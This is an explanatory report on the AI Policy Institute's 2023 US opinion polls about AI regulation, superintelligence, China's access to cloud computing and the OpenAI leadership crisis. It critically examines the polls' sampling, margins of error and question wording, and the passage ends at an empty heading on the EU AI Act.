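# The AI Policy Institute's US Polls on AI Regulation and the OpenAI Crisis, August to December 2023

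## The AI Policy Institute, its polling method and the August 2023 results on legislation

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank and advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, launched it in August 2023, and between then and December it published a series of opinion polls, nearly all of them of voters nationwide. The polls asked Americans about proposed AI laws, superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across most tasks) and Chinese companies' access to American computing power. One followed the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in which the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Congress was weighing how to regulate AI during these months, and AIPI intended its results for lawmakers and the press.

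### What AIPI wanted from polling

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) openly stated its purpose in the release that announced its first results, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It wrote that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues" and to recommend legislation, and that AIPI would fill the gap. Its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". It also wanted to channel those concerns and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Much of the public debate concerned jobs, but AIPI would concentrate on catastrophes and the risk of human extinction.

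The plan assumed that politicians respond to voters and that large majorities of voters favor slowing and regulating AI, so good polling would give politicians a reason to act. AIPI acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other topics because its effects had so far been moderate. This weakened the plan, since lawmakers can safely ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review by a research group that studies the future of AI, put the share of people who called AI the most important political issue at under 1%.

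Colson came to the institute from business and independent research. He co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. The AI Policy Institute now calls itself an "independent research organization", and Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit.

AIPI set out to demonstrate public concern about AI, so it had a stake in the results of its polls. It chose the topics, wrote the arguments that respondents read and decided which results to put in the headline. That is a reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the results. AIPI hired an established pollster for its first two rounds of interviews and published full results alongside its press releases. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalog updated until January 2024, rates the AIPI polls as high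 quality and notes that AIPI is a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

### How an opt-in panel poll works

As far as AIPI has described them, its polls ran online and drew on opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The survey research organization NORC (2025) reported that one panel company, Prodege, recruits members through emails, phone alerts, and banners and messages on its community sites. Because these people are not drawn from a list of the whole population, nobody knows what chance a given American had of being sampled, and NORC notes that it cannot calculate a response rate for such a panel.

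The alternative, recruiting a panel from randomly selected households, is slower. For the panel described in AP-NORC's *October 2023 Methodology* (2023), NORC selected households that each had a known chance of selection, then contacted them by mail, email, telephone and in person. The panel covers about 97% of US households.

People who join opt-in panels differ from the electorate, so the pollster corrects the sample by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. If voters without a degree make up 60% of the electorate but only half the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. To match several traits, pollsters often use raking. They adjust the weights until the sample fits the population on one trait, such as age, then adjust them again for another, such as education. Each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier ones, so they repeat the process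 until all the traits match at once.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes its polling method most fully in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. AIPI bought access to respondents through Cint Exchange, a supplier of web panels, and weighted them by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who click without reading. AIPI published much less about its method in 2023, and its two August releases do not describe the weighting.

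Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster chooses to include. If people who take online surveys think differently about AI from people of the same age, education and vote who don't, weighting won't remove that difference from the results. This is a real concern for a poll about technology, and it is hard to say which way it would skew the results.

AIPI's one piece of evidence on this point comes from 2023, when it paid YouGov, an international polling company, to ask the same kind of sample a set of AIPI's questions in identical words. AIPI reports that the results "tracked closely", but the 2026 report gives no item-by-item figures. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, so the comparison can help show whether AIPI's cheaper source of respondents matches a better-known one, but not whether either matches the people who never join panels.

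AIPI publishes each poll's results in two documents. The toplines give the full questions and overall percentages, often with columns for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The crosstabs break the same answers down by party, race, age, education and past vote. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the file for the June 2026 poll, runs to 82 pages. Results for small groups are imprecise. That poll's 1,007 respondents included 339 Republicans but only 55 Hispanic voters, and a percentage based on 55 people has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, before accounting for weighting.

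### The 2023 waves

AIPI sometimes spread the results of one wave, meaning one round of interviews with one sample, over several press releases. It did so in July and again in September. The September wave supplied the results for *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and, six days later, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. YouGov conducted both waves, though AI Impacts lists the September pollster more specifically as YouGov Blue, a division of the company.

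After September, AIPI named no outside polling firm. It ran the poll behind *Vast Majority of US voters … Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI* itself on Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents. That release gives no interview dates, but AI Impacts files the poll under October 2023, which would put the interviews very close to October 30, when President Biden signed the order. AIPI also described the last two waves of the year as its own work, in *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* and *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, but did not name a platform.

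In late October, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI, also polled Californians about a state AI safety bill, separately from the national series. They published the results as the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*.

| Interviews (2023) | Published | Sample | Who ran the poll | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18–21 | August 9 and 11 | 1,001 voters | YouGov | ±3.3 |
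| September 2–6 | September 13 and 19 | 1,118 voters | YouGov | ±3.2 |
| October 25–26 | Not stated | 1,105 people in California | AIPI and Encode Justice | ±4.4 |
| Not stated; October according to AI Impacts | Not stated | 1,132 registered voters | AIPI, on Lucid | ±3.8 |
| November 29–30 | Not stated | 1,238 registered voters | AIPI, no outside firm or platform named | ±3.9 |
| December 13 | Not stated | 1,222 voters | AIPI, no outside firm or platform named | ±4.2 |

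The populations differ slightly from row to row. AIPI called the July sample "voters", while The Hill's report on the launch, *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, called them registered voters. In the December release, AIPI used both "U.S. adults" and "voters" for the same 1,222 people.

### Working through the margin of error

The margin of error is the range on either side of a result that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin on a proportion p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is one half, at 0.98/√n. For the wave of 1,238 people, this gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points, but AIPI stated 3.9.

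The gap between the two margins of error comes from weighting. When some respondents count several times as much as others, the result depends heavily on a few people and is less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. Because the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (3.9/2.8)², or about 2. The November poll of 1,238 people is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 630.

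| Wave | People | Margin if simple random | Stated margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,001 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 880 |
| September | 1,118 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 940 |
| California | 1,105 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 500 |
| Executive order | 1,132 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 670 |
| November | 1,238 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 630 |
| December | 1,222 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 540 |

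The later samples are about as large as YouGov's or larger, so sample size cannot explain why the margins of error rise after September. The rise coincides with the change in who ran the polls. YouGov selects a representative sample from its panel before weighting, so less weighting is needed. A marketplace may deliver a less representative sample. AIPI's practice of giving careless respondents less weight would make the weights vary more. The undated toplines of the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a later poll of 1,053 people, list "survey engagement" as a weighting variable, and the stated margin of 4.9 points implies a design effect of 2.6.

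Some of the rise may come from a change in how the margin of error was calculated. YouGov's *Immigration and Tourism Changes poll results*, from a later and unrelated survey of 1,129 adult citizens, includes enough detail to check the arithmetic. The smallest weight in that survey was 0.052 and the largest was 5.613. The weights averaged one, and their standard deviation was 0.909. The design effect is approximately one plus the square of the standard deviation, or 1.83, which raises a simple margin of 2.9 to 3.9. YouGov printed the same 3.9 margin and described it as "adjusted for weighting". YouGov's samples can therefore have design effects close to those of AIPI's later polls, and the 1.1 and 1.2 for July and September look low by comparison. AIPI's releases for those two waves do not mention whether the margin includes the adjustment. Without the weights, an outsider cannot tell how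 much of the rise reflects poorer samples and how much reflects a stricter calculation.

Either way, the formula assumes a random sample. People choose to join an opt-in panel, so the stated margin is best read as a minimum.

### The July interviews and the two August releases

AIPI published the general findings on August 9. Of the 1,001 voters, 62% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 21% were more excited than concerned. Most (82%) did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The poll asked about the speed of AI development in several differently worded questions, and in one of them 72% wanted it to be slower. Voters favored a federal agency to regulate AI by 56% to 14%, with 30% unsure, according to The Hill.

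The most quoted number from that release is the share of respondents who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. AIPI's headline gave it as 83%, but the text beneath gave 86%. The breakdown that AI Impacts recorded supports the higher figure, which counts the 28% who thought such an event extremely likely, the 25% who thought it very likely and the 33% who thought it somewhat likely. AIPI still displays 83% on its home page, without a date.

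On August 11 AIPI published a second release, on legislation, based on the same July interviews. The table shows its findings along with the chip question, which AIPI left out of the release but AI Impacts recorded. The column for neither side shows what remains after subtracting support and opposition.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Neither | Argument question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require proof that AI-generated images came from a computer | 76% | 9% | 15% | Yes |
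| Require advanced models to demonstrate safety before release | 65% | 11% | 24% | Yes |
| License developers, evaluate all advanced models for safety and have independent experts audit them | 64% | 13% | 23% | Yes |
| Regulate military AI internationally, as with nuclear weapons | 60% | 17% | 23% | Yes |
| Regulate AI thoroughly (against no regulation) | 58% | 15% | 27% | Yes |
| Regulate the supply chain for specialized chips | 56% | 18% | 26% | Yes |
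| Impose a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% | Not marked as one |

The last column affects how to read the percentages. In an argument question, respondents read a case for a policy and a case against it before answering, and AI Impacts marks every proposal here except the pause as having come "after reading brief arguments". AIPI's later toplines include an example about banning exports of powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. Respondents read that supporters fear Chinese dependence on American technology will advance China's own AI, and that terrorists could use the models in cyber and biological attacks. They then read that critics expect a ban to hurt innovation, favor large companies over small ones and be hard to enforce without threatening open-source AI. They could answer yes, no or don't know.

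Including arguments in the question was reasonable, because few voters in July 2023 probably had a settled view on licensing AI developers, and without the arguments many would have guessed. But the answers measure how people react to two short arguments, both written by AIPI. A real campaign over a bill would expose voters to more arguments, from well-funded advocates, and support could change considerably.

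The licensing question also combines three requirements, so the 64% applies to all three together, and a voter who liked independent audits but disliked licenses could not say so. The question on thorough regulation contrasts the two ends of a range, and the reported figures include no category for someone who wants a few light rules.

The pause had the least support and the most opposition of any proposal. AIPI said in its release that "about half" of voters backed it, which is fair, since 49% with a margin of error of 3.3 points could mean a narrow minority or a narrow majority. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 24 points, far more than the five or six that chance could explain. AIPI added that Republicans backed the pause by two to one and that a plurality of them, but not a majority, wanted thorough regulation.

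Developers train the largest models on large numbers of specialized chips, so a government that regulates who can buy those chips gains some control over who can build such models. On the chip question, voters favored this kind of regulation by 56% to 18%. AIPI left that result out of its August 11 release, along with two argument questions from the July poll. Voters preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation by 57% to 18%, and international to national regulation by 41% to 24%. All three results point the same way as the ones AIPI announced, with more support than opposition, but they are weaker than most of them, so the release made support look somewhat stronger than the full poll did.

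## The September 2023 poll on superintelligence, open models, liability and China

YouGov conducted the interviews for AIPI's second wave from September 2 to 6, 2023, and AIPI published the results in three parts. Its September 13 release dealt mainly with open-source models, caution and company boards, and its September 19 release with liability, political advertising, auditing and China. AIPI gave a result on superintelligence exclusively to Vox, whose reporter Sigal Samuel wrote about it that same week. All these findings come from the same respondents, so they don't independently confirm each other.

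The table gives the main results from the two press releases, with the remainder in the last column.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should powerful AI models be open source? | Yes, 23% | No, 47% | 30% |
| Caution or benefits? | Risks are greater, so err on the side of caution, 71% | Too much caution will cost us benefits, 29% | 0% |
| Why do some AI companies call for strict safety controls? | For the public good, 68% | Out of self-interest, 31% | 1% |
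| Should AI companies have to give regulators a board seat? | Yes, 66% | Not in the release | – |
| Should AI companies be liable for harm from their technology? | Yes, 73% | No, 11% | 16% |
| Should political ads have to disclose their use of AI? | Yes, 77% | No, 10% | 13% |
| Should the government create a body to audit AI? | Yes, 64% | No, 14% | 22% |
| Which threats should come first? | Powerful but unknown, 46% | Weaker but known, 22% | 32% |
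| Which goal matters more? | Keeping AI from bad actors, 65% | Bringing its benefits to everyone, 22% | 13% |
| Should Chinese companies have access to US cloud computing? | Restrict it, 73% | Allow it, 9% | 18% |

### Open models and caution

Developers open-source an AI model by publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer or train it further for a new purpose. In a note to its September 13 release, the AI Policy Institute said it had simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because most respondents probably would not know what weights are.

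AI Impacts records that respondents read brief arguments before answering. A later AI Policy Institute (AIPI) questionnaire, dated May 3, contains an example of such arguments. The file gives no year, but AIPI weighted the sample to the 2020 election, which suggests 2024. The questionnaire defined open-source models as ones whose code is public, so that anyone can use and alter them. It said that supporters believe open release spreads the power and benefits of AI instead of leaving them with a few companies, and that opponents fear bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons or spread propaganda.

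A company can publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights secret, in which case outsiders would have to pay for the training themselves. Anyone drafting a law would need to distinguish code from weights. The distinction probably made little difference to voters, who were reacting to the idea that anybody could get hold of a powerful model.

AIPI said the September 13 results showed "a clear consensus" for safeguards. That is too strong for open models, where opponents outnumbered supporters two to one but made up less than half the sample.

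The result on caution, 71% to 29%, looks much more decisive than the one on open models, but much of the difference may come from the format. The two answers on caution add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had only two options and no "don't know". If the 30% who took neither side on open models are left out, that result becomes 67% to 33%, close to the split on caution. AIPI's May 3 questionnaire also shows how much the format can matter. When respondents could choose only between faster and slower AI progress, 83% chose slower. When the same people could answer "not sure", 50% agreed that it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly. Stopping or significantly slowing progress is also more drastic than just slowing it, so the format does not explain the whole gap.

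AIPI's headline on the caution question was that voters "Say AI Risks Outweigh Benefits". But the answer that 71% chose, as AIPI reported it, combined two opinions, that the risks are greater than the benefits and that we should err on the side of caution. Many people hold only the second, like a patient who expects a new drug to do more good than harm but still wants careful trials first.

The poll also asked about the motives of companies that call for strict safety controls, and 68% of voters thought these companies were trying to do what was best for the public. Critics, by contrast, suspected the largest developers of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals. In July, most voters had not trusted technology executives to regulate themselves. The two poll results are compatible, because a voter can distrust an industry and still welcome a company's request for outside rules.

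In the poll, 66% of voters wanted to require AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. A board appoints the chief executive and approves the company's strategy, so a regulator with a seat would share responsibility for decisions that regulators normally judge from outside. AIPI also reported that almost three times as many voters saw a liberal bias in AI models as saw a conservative one.

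### Liability, disclosure and the choice of threats

The most popular proposal of the wave was a law requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI. The AI Policy Institute reported that 77% of voters supported it, including 64% who supported it strongly. This is the only result in either release that separates strong from mild support.

Support for making AI companies liable was nearly as high, at 73% to 11%. A liability law would have to specify whether a company owes damages only when it was careless or whenever its model causes harm, and how to divide the blame between the company and a customer who misused the model. Voters who supported liability in principle may well have disagreed on these points.

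The auditing proposal drew 64% support, the same share as July's broader licensing proposal.

AIPI also asked voters to choose between priorities. By 46% to 22%, they preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" over "weaker known near term threats". The wording probably affected the answers a good deal, because the labels already rank the two kinds of threat. In the May 3 version, the known threats were misinformation and bias, and respondents heard that AI was already causing them. People who consider misinformation the graver danger had no way to reject the word "weaker". Even with wording that favored them, the unknown threats fell short of a majority, and almost a third of voters chose neither.

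By contrast, AI Impacts records that when AIPI asked about seven possible risks from AI in July, respondents were most concerned about its use to hack their personal data (81%), which is a familiar, near-term threat. Voters may accept that regulators should prepare for unknown dangers and still worry most about known ones, but the September question does not give enough support to AIPI's preferred reading, that the public shares its focus on catastrophe.

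The choice between keeping AI from bad actors (65%) and bringing its benefits to everyone (22%) has a similar problem. The May 3 version referred to keeping "dangerous models" from bad actors, and few people would call that a low priority. The result shows which goal voters put first when they had to choose, but it doesn't answer the harder policy question of how much benefit they would give up.

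### The superintelligence result

An unsigned summary of Samuel's Vox article, *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should*, reported 63% support for regulation that would actively prevent superintelligent AI. That is a majority by well over the margin of error, and the remaining 37% includes both opponents and people who were unsure. On September 19, AIPI also reported that 67% of the same voters wanted to restrict the power of AI models.

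The majority's aim is less clear. *AI vs. public opinion*, a Politico newsletter (Schreckinger, 2023), also described the result as support for regulation to "prevent" superintelligence, but PC Gamer quoted the question as being about "delaying" it. A voter who wants ten more years of safety research before anyone builds such a system supports delay but not a permanent ban. AIPI's July poll suggests that this distinction could affect the numbers, since far more voters wanted to slow AI down than backed a legally enforced pause.

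If the question was about delay, the headline overstated the result, because some of the 63% may have been willing to see superintelligence built eventually. A safer summary is that most voters wanted regulation to hold it back. The headline also imprecisely attributed the view to "Americans", because YouGov had interviewed voters.

The coverage also blurred the distinction between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The summary of the Vox article treats the two as the same. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, while superintelligence would far exceed them. A voter could accept AGI and oppose superintelligence, so a result about superintelligence is weak evidence of voters' views on AGI.

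### Samuel's case for public consent

In *AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm "no thank you."*, Samuel used the poll to argue that building superintelligence is a political decision, which a few chief executives had made on everyone's behalf. Public debate at the time centered on how to control superintelligence and largely skipped the question of whether to build it. Samuel cited the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who likewise regards AGI as a choice society can make rather than something inevitable.

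Samuel also set out the industry's case for superintelligence in a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"*. In the industry's view, superintelligence could produce cures for diseases and better clean energy, and could raise productivity so much that the profits might relieve global poverty. The industry also argues that if someone is going to build it, it is better for the United States to build it before China does.

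Samuel replied that the past decade, and social media above all, had taught Americans to doubt that new technology is good by default. The executives added to that doubt by openly predicting mass unemployment and a broken economic system. This explains why the public might refuse the bargain, but it does not show that the bargain is bad. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, which Samuel did not weigh in his reply.

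Samuel's *Objection 1* (2024), a newsletter published a year later, answers three objections to the argument. One is that people consent to AI by using it, as 100 million did within two months of ChatGPT's launch. Samuel responds that consent has to be informed and free, but many users do not know how much energy the systems consume, and many adopt technology because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel, for example, keeps an account on X only because journalists are expected to have one. In any case, Samuel argues, using a chatbot would not amount to approving the larger project of building AGI.

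That last step relies on distinguishing AGI from narrow AI, which does one specific task. Samuel welcomes narrow AI and gives predicting protein shapes, copy-editing and writing code as examples. But people commonly use general-purpose chatbots for editing and coding, and the companies that sell those chatbots are trying to build AGI. Regulators would find it hard to protect the products Samuel likes while stopping work toward AGI.

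Requiring informed consent also weakens the poll as evidence. If regular ChatGPT users know too little for their use to count as consent, then voters asked about a technology that did not yet exist could hardly give an informed refusal.

Samuel also addresses the objection that ordinary people are too ignorant to tell innovators what to do. In response, Samuel quotes Colson, who said that policymakers should ask voters what direction they want society to go in, but should not take "the specifics of how to solve these problems" from them. Samuel considers whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all to be a question of direction. This division of labor is reasonable, and it makes the wording of the superintelligence question more important. Whether to delay a technology or forbid it is also a question of direction, so a poll meant to guide policymakers has to distinguish between them.

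The remaining objection is that nobody can stop technological progress. Samuel points to human cloning, which scientists have not pursued, and to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from stationing nuclear weapons in space. Biologists also organized a moratorium on certain genetic experiments around the 1975 Asilomar conference. These cases are good evidence that societies can restrain a technology, but weaker precedents for public consent, because diplomats negotiated the treaty and the scientists at Asilomar restrained themselves.

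### Chinese access to American cloud computing

The question on China concerned rented computing power. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them remotely from an American cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, train a model on them and download the result. The export rule did not cover this because the chips stayed in the provider's data center.

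The AI Policy Institute's May 3 questionnaire presents cloud limits as a way to close this gap. AIPI told respondents that supporters see the limits as "the right next step" after the chip controls, while critics expect them to push Chinese companies toward local hardware, which would speed up China's own chip industry, and to damage business relations with an important partner. The questionnaire dates the chip controls to "last year", which would have been correct in September 2023, so AIPI may have reused the earlier wording. The date would also fit a 2024 poll if AIPI meant the October 2023 tightening of the controls.

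If the September respondents read similar text, it mentioned the chip controls only as background, and respondents who thought the original controls were a mistake could not say so. The 73% to 9% result therefore shows strong support for extending the controls to cloud services, but only indirectly suggests support for the original controls.

It is also unclear why voters gave this answer. When AIPI released the result, Colson said that voters were concerned about AI advancement "but not about the U.S falling behind China". The summary of the Vox article partly supports this, reporting that most respondents rejected the "better us than them" argument in every version of the question. A voter who wants nobody to build superintelligence would have good reason to reject that argument and to cut off Chinese companies. But a voter who wants the United States to stay ahead would also cut them off,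 so the cloud question doesn't show which of these motives voters had.

AIPI appears not to have asked directly about the chip export controls in 2023. Its closest question, in July, was about the supply chain for specialized chips, and AI Impacts' summary of that question does not mention China or exports.

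## October to December 2023: the executive order, the OpenAI crisis and the EU AI Act

From late October, AIPI's national polls covered events in the news, which were the president's executive order on AI, the leadership crisis at OpenAI and the EU AI Act. By then AIPI was running the polls itself, with wider margins of error than YouGov's. The press is more likely to report polls about current events, but respondents often know little about the event beyond what the pollster tells them.

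### President Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which gave instructions to federal agencies and needed no vote in Congress. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. It also directed agencies to prepare guidance on labeling AI-generated content.

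The AI Policy Institute found that 69% of voters supported the executive order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents, so it must have been in the high seventies among Democrats. That is a narrow partisan gap for an order issued by a Democratic president a year before an election.

Ipsos, a commercial polling company that does not campaign on AI, asked about the same order in November. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported each of four parts of the order: standards for testing whether AI systems are safe, best practices for detecting AI content, guidance to keep AI from discriminating in housing and other federal programs, and work with other countries on responsible AI. Only 43% of Republicans supported more federal money for AI research, compared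 with 60% of Democrats.

The Ipsos results support AIPI's claim of bipartisan backing. Republicans supported the four ideas slightly more than the order as a whole, perhaps because some disliked the president or the spending. Ipsos also surveyed Americans in general, while AIPI's polling covered registered voters, so a gap of about six points may mean nothing.

AIPI also found that 75% of voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much. "More" is ambiguous because the interviews took place around the time of the signing. Some voters may have wanted the government to go beyond the order, while others may have regarded the order as the extra regulation they wanted.

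Asked about large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, 71% of voters thought that testing and monitoring were important and should be strengthened, while 10% thought such requirements unduly restricted companies. The first answer combines two opinions, and neither answer fits a voter who considered the order's requirements about right. The result shows that few voters objected to monitoring, but the 71% probably overstates how many wanted to strengthen it.

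The executive order required federally funded researchers to buy made-to-order DNA only from laboratories that screen each request for sequences from dangerous pathogens. AIPI also asked about extending this requirement to companies without federal funding, which 61% of respondents supported and 12% opposed.

According to AIPI, the most popular parts of the order were testing, disclosure of AI use and preventing companies from training powerful models "without Americans' knowledge". The last description overstates the order's requirement, since companies had to report to the government, not to the public.

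### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI had an unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a profit-making company. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. According to GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, the board never explained its reasons, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees and its lead investor, Microsoft, joined the campaign to bring Altman back. Altman returned on Wednesday, November 22, with a new board. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reported that the old board had clashed with Altman over safety and favored slower development.

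People who already disagreed about AI drew opposite lessons from the OpenAI crisis. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) reported that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, defended Altman and scorned the board, while their opponents called for rapid regulation.

AIPI polled nearly 1,300 people nationwide on November 20 and 21, during the crisis, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, according to *What people actually think about AI*, an edition of a POLITICO newsletter (Robertson, 2023). The published findings concern general policy goals, not the events at OpenAI. Many are reported as net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against.

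The goal of "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" had net support of 56 points. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list by the campaign group PauseAI, gives matching figures of 70% for and 14% against. An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI had much less support. Robertson put it at 41%, while PauseAI lists 49% for and 20% against, so the sources conflict, but neither shows a majority.

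The September poll left open whether voters wanted to delay superintelligence or forbid it, and these results help answer that. The popular goal included the word "quickly", so it called for delay, while the less popular treaty was an outright ban. The comparison is imperfect because some voters may have objected to treaties rather than to a ban, but it suggests that support for delaying superintelligence was much broader than support for prohibiting it.

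Voters made a similar distinction on political advertising. Banning all political ads that use AI-generated images or voices of real people had net support of only 15 points, compared with 60 for preventing AI impersonations of people without their consent. Robertson suggested party differences might explain the weak result, since net support for the ad ban was 29 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. But even the Democratic figure was less than half the overall figure for preventing impersonations. In September, 77% had supported requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI, so many voters seem to have wanted labels on such ads but not a ban.

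### Did the crisis change opinion on regulation?

In the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* of November 29 and 30, most voters (59%) thought "the leadership chaos at OpenAI" increased the need for government regulation of AI, while 13% thought it reduced the need and 28% saw no effect or had no view. AIPI's release paraphrases the question instead of printing it. If respondents also read the word "chaos", the wording nudged them toward saying that the need had increased.

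Colson said the saga had made it "abundantly clear to Americans" that the country could not leave the governing of AI to private companies. His statement describes a lesson people learned from the crisis, but AIPI had asked them to judge what the crisis implied. Both someone who had wanted regulation for years and someone who had never thought about the matter until that week could truthfully answer that the crisis increased the need for it.

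The 59% who thought the crisis strengthened the case for regulation had not necessarily changed their minds. In October, a month before the crisis poll, 75% of voters already wanted the government to do more. The crisis may have persuaded some voters, but all of the 59% could have come from that group. In that case, the crisis persuaded nobody, and another 16% of voters wanted more regulation without thinking that the crisis strengthened the case.

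To detect a change, a pollster has to ask comparable samples the same question before and after the event. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) came close to doing this. Its *NEW POLL* of January 1, 2024, a survey of 1,264 voters, repeated several questions from July. AI Impacts recorded the July answers.

| Statement or choice | July 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% agree, 26% disagree | 56% agree, 27% disagree |
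| Go slowly and deliberately, or speed up | 82% slowly, 8% speed up | 77% slowly, 8% speed up |
| Technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves | 82% agree, 13% disagree | 68% agree, disagreement not stated |
| The next two years of AI progress will be faster or slower than the last two | 77% faster, 6% slower | 65% faster, 10% slower |

The result on executives is the most informative, because the crisis showed a company very publicly failing to govern itself. Agreement fell by 14 points, when it should have risen if the crisis had shaken voters' trust.

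On the two questions about speed, agreement fell by five or six points while disagreement hardly changed, so more people took neither side. This doesn't show that voters had come to trust the industry. AIPI had replaced YouGov between the two polls, and a different source of respondents could easily produce that pattern. The polls were also half a year apart, with other news in between. The comparison gives no sign that the crisis increased public concern, but the change of pollster could have hidden a small rise.

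A later result suggests that roughly six in ten voters would see trouble at OpenAI as a reason to regulate AI, whatever the trouble is. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team for long-term AI risk. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of May 18 described this to voters, and 59% again thought that events at OpenAI increased the case for regulation. The exact match with the earlier figure is partly luck, as the margin of error was 5.2 points.

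### Who should be liable?

AIPI summarized its November findings on liability in two incompatible ways. At the top of its release, it wrote that most Americans want to hold both the company that created an AI and the person who used it to commit a crime liable. Further down, it wrote that respondents generally think "AI model developers, not end users" should be liable.

The figures given for the second claim do not support it. Of those polled, 68% would hold companies liable if people used their models to create nude images of someone without consent, and 74% would do so if someone used a model to create a new virus. A voter who agrees with both could also want to punish the user who made the images or the virus.

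The third figure, the highest of the three, may show support for holding users liable rather than developers, the opposite of AIPI's summary. According to AIPI, 75% considered the company liable "if they use a model to racially discriminate" against job applicants. The company that uses a model to choose among applicants is normally the employer, which is an end user.

AIPI's next survey, its *Poll* of December 13, offered a clearer choice. In it, 53% of respondents would hold Stability AI liable when people used its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make fake pornographic images of real people without their consent, while 26% would hold "only the individuals" responsible. The word "only" implies that the first answer also allows for punishing the individuals. The version at the top of the November release, in which both are liable, therefore better describes what voters wanted.

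The December question also shows how much the answer options matter. Support for holding the developer liable over nearly the same offense fell from 68% to 53% in two weeks. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points between these two polls. The December version named a company and let respondents blame only the individuals, which probably drew away some of those who had agreed in November. In the AI Policy Institute's October poll of Californians, 63% wanted AI companies held liable and 14% were opposed. Some of that 63% might likewise have blamed users if the poll had offered that answer.

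### Drones and effective accelerationism

AIPI's November 29–30 poll also asked whether automated drones should be able to decide on their own to kill people. Of the voters surveyed, 74% said no and 10% said yes. AIPI presented this as opposition to "recent moves by the Pentagon", without naming the moves. In August 2023 the Pentagon had announced a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Voters who answered no did not necessarily oppose that program, because a drone can fly and find targets by itself and still need a person's approval to fire.

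In the previous week's poll, 59% had supported a related treaty banning AI from "drone warfare and the nuclear chain of command". The question combined two very different uses, so a voter who wanted to keep AI away from nuclear weapons but saw a need for armed drones had no good answer.

AIPI also asked voters about effective accelerationism, the movement whose supporters had cheered for Altman. It described the group in one sentence as wanting to do everything possible to speed up AI and believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. Given this description, 13% of voters viewed the group favorably and 65% unfavorably.

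Many adherents would accept the second half of that sentence. "Everything possible" is harsher because it suggests that they would accept any harm. AIPI's summary of the description also leaves out their reasons, such as faster medical research or economic growth. Most voters had probably never heard of the movement, so the 65% were judging a slogan. The result is consistent with the large majorities for slower AI development in AIPI's other polls but adds little to them.

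### The EU AI Act

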